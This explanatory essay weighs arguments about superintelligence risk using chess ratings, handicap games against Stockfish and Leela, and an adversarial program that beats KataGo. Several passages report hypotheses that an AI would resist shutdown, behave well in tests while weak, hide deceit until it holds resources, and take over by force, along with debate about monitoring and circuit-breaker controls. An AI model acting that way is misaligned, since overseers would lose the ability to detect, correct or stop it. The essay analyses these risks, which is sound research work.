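# Reasoning about superintelligence from present capabilities: chess, known technologies and risk policy

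## The argument and its four steps

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Nobody has built one. Researchers, philosophers and, more recently, politicians disagree about whether such a system would endanger humanity, and much of their disagreement is about how far anyone can reason about a machine that does not exist. One side calls the danger science fiction, while the other says it follows from things people have already seen, namely technologies that can kill on a large scale, AI systems in daily use, and how fast those systems have improved.

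The dispute intensified in September 2026, when several employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. One of the company's safety researchers put the chance that AI could kill everyone in the next ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered a day later in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writing that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligent machine or even knows whether one is possible. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blamed the companies, describing the whole idea as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

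The psychologist Steven Pinker called most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous". His *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) began with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that consumes human bodies as raw material. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast "AI 2027", replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He said his case needs "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

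### Agents, benchmarks and exotic assumptions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, without a person approving each one. It might run a program, read the result, send an email and choose what to do next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with humans. Most of the curves that people extrapolate to predict future AI capabilities show benchmark scores.

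Writers define "superintelligence" differently. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the danger for two decades, uses the word only for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Including military superiority makes it nearly true by definition that such a system would win a conflict, so the claim that mainly needs defending is that someone will build one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, would rather drop the word. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for focusing instead on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans barely differ in biology from their distant ancestors, but only modern humans have the tools and knowledge to alter the planet's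 climate.

"Exotic assumptions" are premises that go well beyond what engineers have built or observed. Three come up repeatedly: new physics, self-replicating nanomachines (molecular-scale factories that copy themselves), and unlimited self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one and nothing slows the cycle. The mathematician I. J. Good called this last process an "intelligence explosion". Critics say the warnings depend on it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says this about two prominent warnings of 2025, "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newport calls self-improvement a rhetorical crutch that lets people skip the technical details.

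Modest self-improvement is ordinary. Narayanan acknowledges that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but he argues that little follows from this, because delegating tasks to an AI, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are different things, and the first can happen without the last.

### The four steps

The argument that tries to do without exotic assumptions runs as follows.

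1. Outcome prediction: a much more capable agent tends to reach its goal even when weaker agents oppose it. An observer can foresee that result without foreseeing the steps, as a chess novice can foresee that the grandmaster will win.
2. Lower-bound argument: a more capable system can do at least what a weaker, better understood one could do. Skilled humans could already do great harm with known technologies, so a superintelligence could as well.
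3. Trend extrapolation: the measured progress of AI, extended forward, leads to systems of this kind soon enough to matter for present decisions.
4. Policy step: governments and companies should therefore act before anyone has demonstrated the harm.

Knowing which side is more capable helps predict an outcome only where skill decides it, rather than luck or a large head start. Capability also has to carry over from the contests in which people have measured it to the one that matters. Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook is the most widely used, openly makes that leap in a passage MIRI quotes, where he calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that games are misleading here. They argue that computers easily beat humans at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks reward so heavily. In many other tasks,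 they argue, chance limits performance and trained humans are already near that limit. They add that an AI would face people who have AI of their own, though they concede that in chess the human half of such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

Pinker, whom Alexander quotes, objects that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that abilities rise together in practice, since the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. MIRI thinks the real world is worse for the weaker side than chess because it offers an attacker many more options. That seems right, but a world with more options also has more ways for the attacker's plans to go wrong.

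The lower-bound argument doesn't require guessing what a superintelligence would invent, since it counts only means that already exist. Eric Drexler's exploratory engineering, the analysis of devices that nobody can yet build but that known physical law allows, would raise the bound but require a longer chain of inference. Existing technology must, however, be able to cause as much harm as the conclusion claims, and scenarios often fail to meet this requirement. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes one ending of "AI 2027", in which an AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons, lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Drones exist, but a pathogen that silently infects nearly the whole species and waits for a trigger does not. A strict lower bound covers some cruder attack, and showing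 that such an attack would lead to extinction requires a separate argument.

The AI must also get hold of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to disaster into two causal links, one from growing capability to power and one from power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up on breaking the first link and try to make a powerful AI benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would break the first link with methods from ordinary engineering, such as giving a program only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it, and fitting circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit. MIRI replies that an AI buried underground with no network connection would be safe but useless, and that companies give AI access because they build it to change the world.

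Trend extrapolation works only if the curve tracks the right ability and continues far enough. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that machine learning has seen many short-lived trends and that data and computing power might become too expensive to sustain this one. The philosopher Dan Williams reports that three years later the curves are still rising and, on one widely used measure, have steepened. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability. MIRI gives a physical reason to doubt that it will. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas a developer who wants ten times the computing power can often connect ten times as many chips.

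It is also unclear what the curves measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a solved benchmark to a false summit, from which climbers see that the peak is still ahead. This is a reason not to treat a high score as general ability, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI is advancing. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, makes a similar distinction from the sceptics' side, arguing that the best objections concern how fast and how far AI will go rather than its direction.

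Some critics want to know what mechanism would produce superintelligence before they will discuss trends in AI capabilities. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagines a speaker who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first demand to know why anyone expects the clone. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that the comparison leaves out the relevant facts. The researcher argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the animal, and founders of the field said it might wipe out humanity, people should certainly be giving talks about fences.

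The policy step compares the expected loss a policy would prevent with the burden it would impose. In the simplest accounting, early action is worthwhile when p × r × L exceeds C, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of that probability which the policy removes, L the loss and C the burden of the policy. Newport traces the movement's thinking to cases in which an enormous L makes up for a tiny p. The researcher who answered him thinks this picture is wrong, and puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years near one half. To get p, one must multiply that figure by the chance that superintelligence, once built, causes a catastrophe, and critics doubt that anyone can estimate such a number well enough to base policy on it. For C, O'Shaughnessy cites attention drawn away from harms that AI already does, and licensing rules that small firms and open-source developers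 would struggle to meet.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting. If clear evidence will come while there is still time to use it, waiting does little harm. MIRI thinks it will not come in time, because nobody can predict the point of no return. The European Union leans towards precaution, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe, while the United States prefers to regulate after known harms or market failures. People can also support intervention for other reasons. Newport rejects superintelligence but still wants outsiders to rein in OpenAI and Anthropic, because he expects their pursuit of it to cause "more cyber mayhem". Narayanan wants regulators to watch for a closed loop in which AI builds AI without human oversight, which he considers a more tractable target than superintelligence.

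### The premise about goals

An AI that could defeat humanity is a threat only if it has misaligned goals, that is, if it pursues something that conflicts with what people want. The four steps do not show that a superintelligence would have such goals, and the policy step does not follow without that premise. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, lists the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity separately from the claim that it would almost surely want something with that side effect.

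The usual case for the premise starts from the fact that developers train a modern AI system on its behaviour rather than writing goals into it. MIRI expects this training to instil some stand-in for the intended goal, much as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants and produced creatures that crave sweet and fatty food. Resources help with almost any goal and a shutdown hinders it, so even an AI with innocent-looking aims would have a motive to resist control. Tests may miss this motive, because a system with no real chance of seizing power has good reason to behave. MIRI adds that most possible goals would be bad for humans. But developers do not choose goals at random, since they train for helpful conduct and reject systems that misbehave. Whether this selects for good goals or only for good behaviour is an open question. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on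 giving AIs safe motivations*, considers the problem real and outlines how researchers might solve it. Others invoke comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a superior party gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this fails once the stronger party gains more from overpowering the weaker one than from trade, and points to what happened to horses after the automobile.

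### MIRI's full statement and the people on each side

*The Problem* sets out the whole case at essay length. MIRI put it on its website in February 2025, and Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) posted it on the forum LessWrong that August. It makes five claims: AI will not stop at the human level; a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently; those goals will probably be the wrong ones; wrong goals would be lethal; and a sufficiently aggressive policy can still prevent the catastrophe. Three of the five are about goals, which suggests how much the case depends on the premise that the four steps omit. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at more than 90%. They want a worldwide halt, starting with an "off switch", for which governments would identify the developers, track the hardware and confine advanced work to a limited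 number of monitored sites.

MIRI's essay makes exotic assumptions, including a self-improvement loop and self-replicating machinery that could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. It does not rely on the loop alone, since it also argues that AI has overtaken humans in one narrow field after another without such a loop. Even its "minimum floor" is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and so do about two hundred years of work a week. MIRI grants that experiments would slow them down. But it supports the speed figure by comparing transistors with neurons, and the speed of a component does not determine how fast a system built from it thinks. The floor is a forecast about future machines rather than a strict lower bound, which would start from what human experts can do at human speed.

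Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, wrote the book-length version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that we can predict the outcome without being able to predict the details, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as their "one easy call". A reviewer in Lawfare thinks three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the simplest form of the lower-bound argument, that AI systems no smarter than humans could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together.

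Among the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still holds this view, barring a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman question outcome prediction. They expect AI to surpass people at many well-defined tasks, but think greater skill helps much less in long-range strategy, where events are too noisy for anyone to calculate far ahead.

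## Chess on equal terms: predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess is the usual example of outcome prediction, the first of the four steps. Both players start with the same pieces and know what counts as winning.

A beginner who can name the likely winner still cannot predict all the moves. Stockfish is a free chess program that plays far better than any human. A beginner who could predict its move in every position could play those moves against anyone and win as often as Stockfish does. So anyone who plays worse than Stockfish must fail to predict at least some of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, applies this argument to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help when they wrote a program that played better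 than they did.

A reader commented under the entry that a person could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact moves. This would take impossibly long, so the principle is about what people can work out in the time they have. The principle also applies only to games too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an adult who knows the best replies can draw every game, however intelligent the opponent. Even in chess, people can guess plenty of moves correctly. A beginner can often see that Stockfish will recapture a queen.

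In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the argument into a proof about superintelligence. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out only complete prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance, and might predict an overall outcome without predicting the steps towards it.

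### How an observer can know the result

Yudkowsky explained the idea in his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G, and admits that he is too weak a player to tell their chess apart. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find himself, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help him predict the next move, but it does lead him to predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against that belief.

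His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he does not know. At each crossing he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, yet he is confident enough of reaching the airport to accept the ride when he has a flight to catch. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and took entirely different roads. Few predictions work this way. A precise model of the solar system, for example, usually starts from the planets' current positions and calculates forward. Some problems have a shortcut, such as predicting that a coin that turns over once a minute will show the same face after a hundred minutes as at the start. But the same shortcut works just as easily for minute 37, whereas Yudkowsky can predict the destination without being able to predict any of the turns. He needs to know only that the friend wants him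 to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

The result is predictable because the driver chooses each turn to produce it. If a road is closed, the driver takes another route to the same destination. Similarly, someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people come in. Outcome prediction therefore depends on the agent's ability to correct for whatever gets in its way, not on anything mysterious about intelligence. A driver has to correct for traffic, while a chess player has to correct for an opponent who is trying to make the plan fail, and so must be good relative to that opponent.

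Yudkowsky and Soares replace Kasparov with Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. They could not predict its moves against them but could easily predict that it would win, and they expect the same of AI systems that act in the real world. A footnote addresses how anyone can be surer of the result than of the moves, when the rules of chess are fully known and the moves determine the result. They answer that the rules define an enormous structure of possible games, which neither humans nor Stockfish can survey, and that a stronger player knows more about that structure. When Stockfish surprises a weaker opponent with a move, the opponent learns that the rules have a consequence they had missed, and should expect the game to go worse for them.

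### An opponent just as unpredictable, but random

Being unpredictable does not by itself show that a player is strong. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move, such as 5% to each of twenty moves if the observer has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer is exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play no better than the observer's own guesses.

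Deep Blue and RandomBlue differ most clearly after a surprising move. Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates that the move gives it a higher chance of winning than any other legal move. If the observer thought the move was poor, it is most likely better than it looked, and the observer should raise their estimate of Deep Blue's chance of winning. When RandomBlue plays an unlikely move, it has probably drawn a bad one at random, and the observer should expect to beat it sooner.

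Arbital calls the observer's position "Vingean uncertainty", in which people become less confident of an agent's exact actions and more confident of the final outcome. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who recalled that he never wrote the important story, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge was more pessimistic than Arbital. He thought that extrapolation breaks down once greater intelligences exist and that the world then passes beyond human understanding, whereas Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

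### How sure the observer should be

The larger the gap in skill, the more confident the observer can be, and Elo ratings put numbers on this. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score in a game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one, and each further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten again.

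A player rated 1100 who faces an engine (a chess program) rated 3549 is 2449 points behind, or 6.12 steps of 400. Since 10 to the power 6.12 is about 1.3 million, the player should score about one point in 1.3 million games. For a grandmaster rated 2800 against an engine rated 3600, the gap is exactly two steps, so E = 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. The grandmaster could get that score without winning a game, by drawing two and losing 99.

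Both results apply the formula to rating gaps larger than anyone has checked. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) built a model from 7.67 million tournament games and compared it with the formula for gaps of up to 600 points. Milvang's earlier analysis had found that real results did not follow the official table, and in March 2024 the world chess federation, FIDE, compressed its ratings to bring the results and the table back into line. For many years FIDE treated any gap above 400 points as 400 when it updated any player's rating. According to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, even a player rated 500 or 600 points higher would probably give up at least one draw in ten or twenty games.

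The formula also underestimates the scores of human underdogs and overestimates those of engine underdogs. Berg found this in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, using 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 between engines. The formula gives a player rated 2400 an expected score of about 6% with the white pieces against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872. Berg's correction, which partly reflects the advantage of moving first, raises this to about 15%. Berg cautions that the estimate may be less accurate for a player as exceptional as Carlsen.

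Neither of Berg's databases includes games between humans and engines, which makes the two worked examples even less reliable. Ratings compare only players within the same pool, as the chess site Lichess warns, and engines mostly play other engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants that rearrange the starting pieces. Carlsen led the human list with 2840 in May 2026, according to Chess.com's *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700*. A hobbyist in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* converts engine ratings to the human scale by multiplying by 0.70 and adding 840. This is only a rule of thumb, but it shows how much the predictions depend on the scale. It would lower the 3600 engine to 3360, raising the grandmaster's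 expected score from 1% to nearly 4% and the weaker player's from one point in 1.3 million games to one in about 360,000.

Stockfish's developers consider a proper measurement almost impossible, because a human would have to play the program long enough to get at least a few draws and wins. So nobody knows the exact odds, but the engine is the overwhelming favourite on any of these scales.

Greater skill stops winning games once both sides play nearly perfectly. Berg found that draws between equally rated engines rise from 46% of games to 84% as the ratings increase. Stockfish's developers put the draw rate close to 100% for the very best engines starting from balanced positions, so testers who want decisive games use openings that favour one side. The newest version, Stockfish 19, still gained up to 44 rating points on its predecessor in tests, but the improvement would make no practical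 difference to a human opponent. A lead in skill decides games only while the weaker side makes mistakes that the stronger can exploit, as humans often do at chess. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the limit in many other tasks, which would make those tasks more like a match between two top engines.

### What chess settles before the first move

Chess also fixes several things in advance that remain unsettled in the world at large, starting with the goal. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. If the friend in the car secretly wanted to go to a casino, good driving would take them both there. Yampolskiy concedes that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in vague terms, such as making the world better. Arbital has a partial answer. Someone who found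 a well-designed alien machine could recognise that it was collecting and distributing energy without knowing what the energy was for. That supports predictions about means, such as an AI gathering resources, but the final result still depends on the unknown goal.

A chess player's goal is also unusually complete, because only the result counts. An AI that set out to cure a disease might succeed but do great damage along the way. Someone who had predicted only the cure would have missed the damage, which mattered more. Yampolskiy thinks most routes to any desirable state of the world are unsafe, usually because of their side effects.

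The rules of chess are fixed and complete, so a stronger player can surprise a weaker one only with consequences of those rules that the weaker player hasn't foreseen. Outside chess, people know some of the rules much better than others. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that chemistry is well enough understood to rule out turning lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents, however clever the chemist. Human psychology is less well understood. New ways of exploiting it have often surprised people, and a smarter agent might find more. But unknown rules also limit the agent. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second before it moves, while an agent in the world must often run an experiment or act on a guess.

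A rating gap in chess measures skill because both players start with equal forces. The main built-in inequality is the first move, which Berg values at about 35 rating points in human games. Humanity and a new AI system would start with very different resources. People hold the power stations, factories and armies, while the AI might run as thousands of copies and react far faster. Ratings from equal games do not show how large a material disadvantage a given lead in skill can overcome.

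A chess rating also summarizes games already played. There are no results from contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so an observer would have to infer the superintelligence's strength in such a contest from its performance at other tasks. That inference is weaker than the chess novice's, and it assumes that different abilities rise together, which Alexander asserts and Pinker doubts.

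Without a record, one could try to reason from the system's design. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on a version of this problem, in which an AI must judge its own more capable successors. The problem is difficult partly because the standard theory of rational choice assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows, including every consequence of the rules of chess. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that the results up to then applied only to limited kinds of decision procedure. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) extends this work to agents that maximise expected utility, but calls its results basic.

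The two players at a chessboard have also agreed to play, and one can gain only what the other loses. The Elo formula gives the expected score if A and B play each other and has no bearing on whether they will. The drive to the airport involves the same kind of prediction as Kasparov's game, yet the friend is helping and nobody has to lose. For a superintelligence that already exists, the chance of its defeating humanity is

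P(defeat) = P(conflict) × P(AI wins, given a conflict)

and chess bears only on the second factor. If that factor were 99% and the chance of a conflict were 5%, the result would still be only about 5%. MIRI's argument that even an AI with harmless aims would have a motive to resist control bears on the first factor. It may be right, but chess does nothing to support it, because chess players are in conflict from the start.

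The chess analogy supports only a conditional prediction. If an agent is far more capable than its opponents at what they are contesting, and neither luck nor a large head start decides the outcome, it will probably reach its goal by steps they did not foresee. This applies whether a superintelligence is trying to help people or defeat them, so an observer needs other evidence to know which kind its developers have built.

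## Handicap chess and beaten Go programs: when the stronger player loses

Chess ratings come from games between equal forces, whereas people would hold nearly all the material resources at the start of a conflict with an AI. Critics of the chess comparison argue that a big enough lead in resources can outweigh a big lead in intelligence. Chess players can test this with an odds game, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing.

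### An amateur with an extra queen

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the blogger titotal, describes his odds games against Stockfish 14 at full strength. He puts his rating at about 1100, which would give him roughly a one-in-a-million chance of winning on equal terms. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten and lost the other only because he blundered his own queen. When it played without its two bishops, he won two games out of four. At rook odds, he lost about twenty games before he drew one and played about thirty more before he won, a win rate of around 2%. He lost every game at knight odds.

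He tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the traditional values (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn), each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king. Stockfish without its queen has 30, so titotal began with 30% more. If the two sides exchange all their bishops and knights, he has 27 points against 18, which is 50% more. Exchanges also leave the engine fewer pieces for setting traps.

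A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, so the point count does not explain why rook odds were so much harder. The extra rook sits in the corner and usually does nothing until late in the game. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by the time he could use the rook he had lost most of his lead. Armies and power stations could similarly be of little help if the decisive events are over before anyone uses them.

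The value of an advantage also depends on who holds it. When titotal was a child, his father could start without his queen and still usually win. The chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near the level of international master (the title below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Weak players soon lose a piece or more by accident, so a head start of one piece hardly matters. Humanity's resources would likewise count for less if governments used them badly.

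titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that he can beat a grandmaster, or Stockfish, if he has an extra queen. Miles's reasoning would also have predicted that Stockfish would reliably beat him at queen odds, and it did not. He concludes that some resource gaps are too large for any intelligence to overcome. A less intelligent AI that people control might therefore defeat a much more intelligent one that they do not.

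He admits that the games give very little evidence about what advantage would be equivalent to a queen in a real conflict. A numerical advantage would have to be much larger than 30%, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. Secrets, new technology, betrayal and a far wider choice of strategies favour the more intelligent side. But an AI that people caught early might face all the world's militaries while still depending on humans for electricity and servers.

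A reader replied that the weak point is the assumption that a hostile AI would be "caught early", because detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence and the AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. I think this is the best objection to the resource argument as a whole.

In a handicap game, both players know they are playing and can see that the queen is missing. An AI that behaved well until it had gathered money, hardware and allies would have reduced humanity's lead before anyone knew there was a contest.

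### Engines trained against human play

Stockfish was also a poor choice of opponent for measuring how far skill can make up for missing pieces, because it looks for the move that does best against the strongest possible reply. A human master giving odds to a beginner would set a trap that an 1100-rated player would probably fall into, but Stockfish passes it up even when it is a queen down, because a perfect opponent would see the trap and gain from it.

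Volunteers have built versions of another free engine, Leela Chess Zero, that play this way. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they trained these versions against Maia, a family of neural networks that imitate human moves. According to Lichess, where the bots play, Leela will retreat a knight to avoid an exchange, even when the retreat is objectively bad, and it steers towards unusual pawn structures that people have little experience of. Avoiding exchanges works directly against titotal's method.

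Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that the project first offered its queen-odds bot as a challenge for lower-rated players. By December 2025, a person needed to be close to international master strength, or about 2400, just to break even with it at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

Online blitz is a weak test of human ability, so a match in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 gave the human players much longer to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 strong players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, and the result corresponds to a rating of 2321 for Leela without the rook. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers,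 one of which ran up to twelve games at once.

The humans who won simplified into endgames where their extra material was decisive. Those who lost usually missed something in a complicated position. Lichess scores the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's analysis. Nobody won with a score below 97%, and some players lost despite scoring 90 to 92%. The rating of 2321 may be a little low, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their official ratings.

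These results overturn titotal's numbers but not his main point. If an even match at queen odds requires a rating of 2400 in blitz and, generously, 1800 in slow chess, an 1100-rated player would be 700 points short even in slow chess. His expected score under the Elo formula would be about 2%, compared with the 90% he scored against Stockfish. This estimate is rough because the value of a queen varies with the players' strength. But a big enough handicap still defeats Leela. A commenter under the LessWrong post, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess in their life, beat it after about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

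So a weaker player can win with a large enough advantage, but it is easy to misjudge how large it must be. Between 2023 and 2025, people trained an engine specifically for handicap games, and a queen's lead that had been ample for an amateur became barely enough for a master. Anyone who estimated how much of a head start humanity needs by watching an AI that had never practised for the contest could make the same mistake.

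### Why thinking time matters

Leela does even better when its opponents have less time. In blitz games at rook odds against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in the slower Jerusalem games. Leela Chess Zero concludes that the slower pace improves human play by about 600 rating points at these odds, somewhat more than the usual estimate of about 500 for ordinary chess. The figure is approximate because the two groups of opponents differed greatly in strength.

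Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, expected the size of the handicap to matter more than it did. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela at knight odds by 14 to 2, then another at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. He drew a match at queen odds, played at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz.

Early in 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Kaufman, who helps run the bots, reports in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes a game with no added time. He then allowed one extra second a move, but several grandmasters and nine international masters still failed. Only Jeffery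 Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize. He lost more games than he won on his first day but finished with a total score of 20 to 14.

Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Three minutes spread over 70 moves is about 2.6 seconds a move, and one extra second per move raises that to 3.6, nearly 40% more. The weaker player is usually winning already and needs time mainly to check each move for traps. One serious mistake by the human lets Leela back into the game, and each further mistake then does more damage. Leela moves within a second or two whatever the time limit, so the human gets nearly all the benefit of extra time.

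This bears on the resource objection because people and AI systems would not take turns. Another of titotal's readers argued that a fast enough AI would find humans about as responsive as plants. If events moved at the speed of software, people would be like a chess player with extra pieces in a blitz game. If the AI had to wait for experiments, deliveries or construction, people would have more time to notice and correct a mistake. Deliberate delays, such as a waiting period before a large money transfer or a change to a power grid, could therefore help people as much as extra resources.

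The much more numerous casual games online probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests two reasons. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing keep playing. People also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a human. A commenter added that players may resign too readily, since the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. The Jerusalem match largely avoids these problems because the organisers set the number of rounds in advance and paid for results. Leela still won most of its games there.

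Rematches also let the humans practise. One commenter, with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first few games against the queen-odds bot but learned to beat it over about 70 games. Xiong also credited earlier practice against the bots. Humanity might not get to practise against a hostile superintelligence, although it could practise against weaker systems.

### A weak program that beats KataGo

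Go provides a different kind of upset, in which the stronger player loses from an equal start. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human under ordinary conditions. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", and more visits normally mean stronger play.

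In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to train a program that would beat KataGo without being good at Go. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but this one, called an adversary, played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own turns, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's internal numbers.

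The first adversary got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and when the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, they trained another.

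The new adversary used a plan that was harder to block. It induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on expensive home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

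Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which in turn beats the amateurs. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so they cannot represent this cycle. An observer who knew only how each program performed against ordinary opponents would have bet on KataGo against the adversary with great confidence and lost nearly every time. Outcome prediction failed here even though Go has fixed rules, no luck and equal forces.

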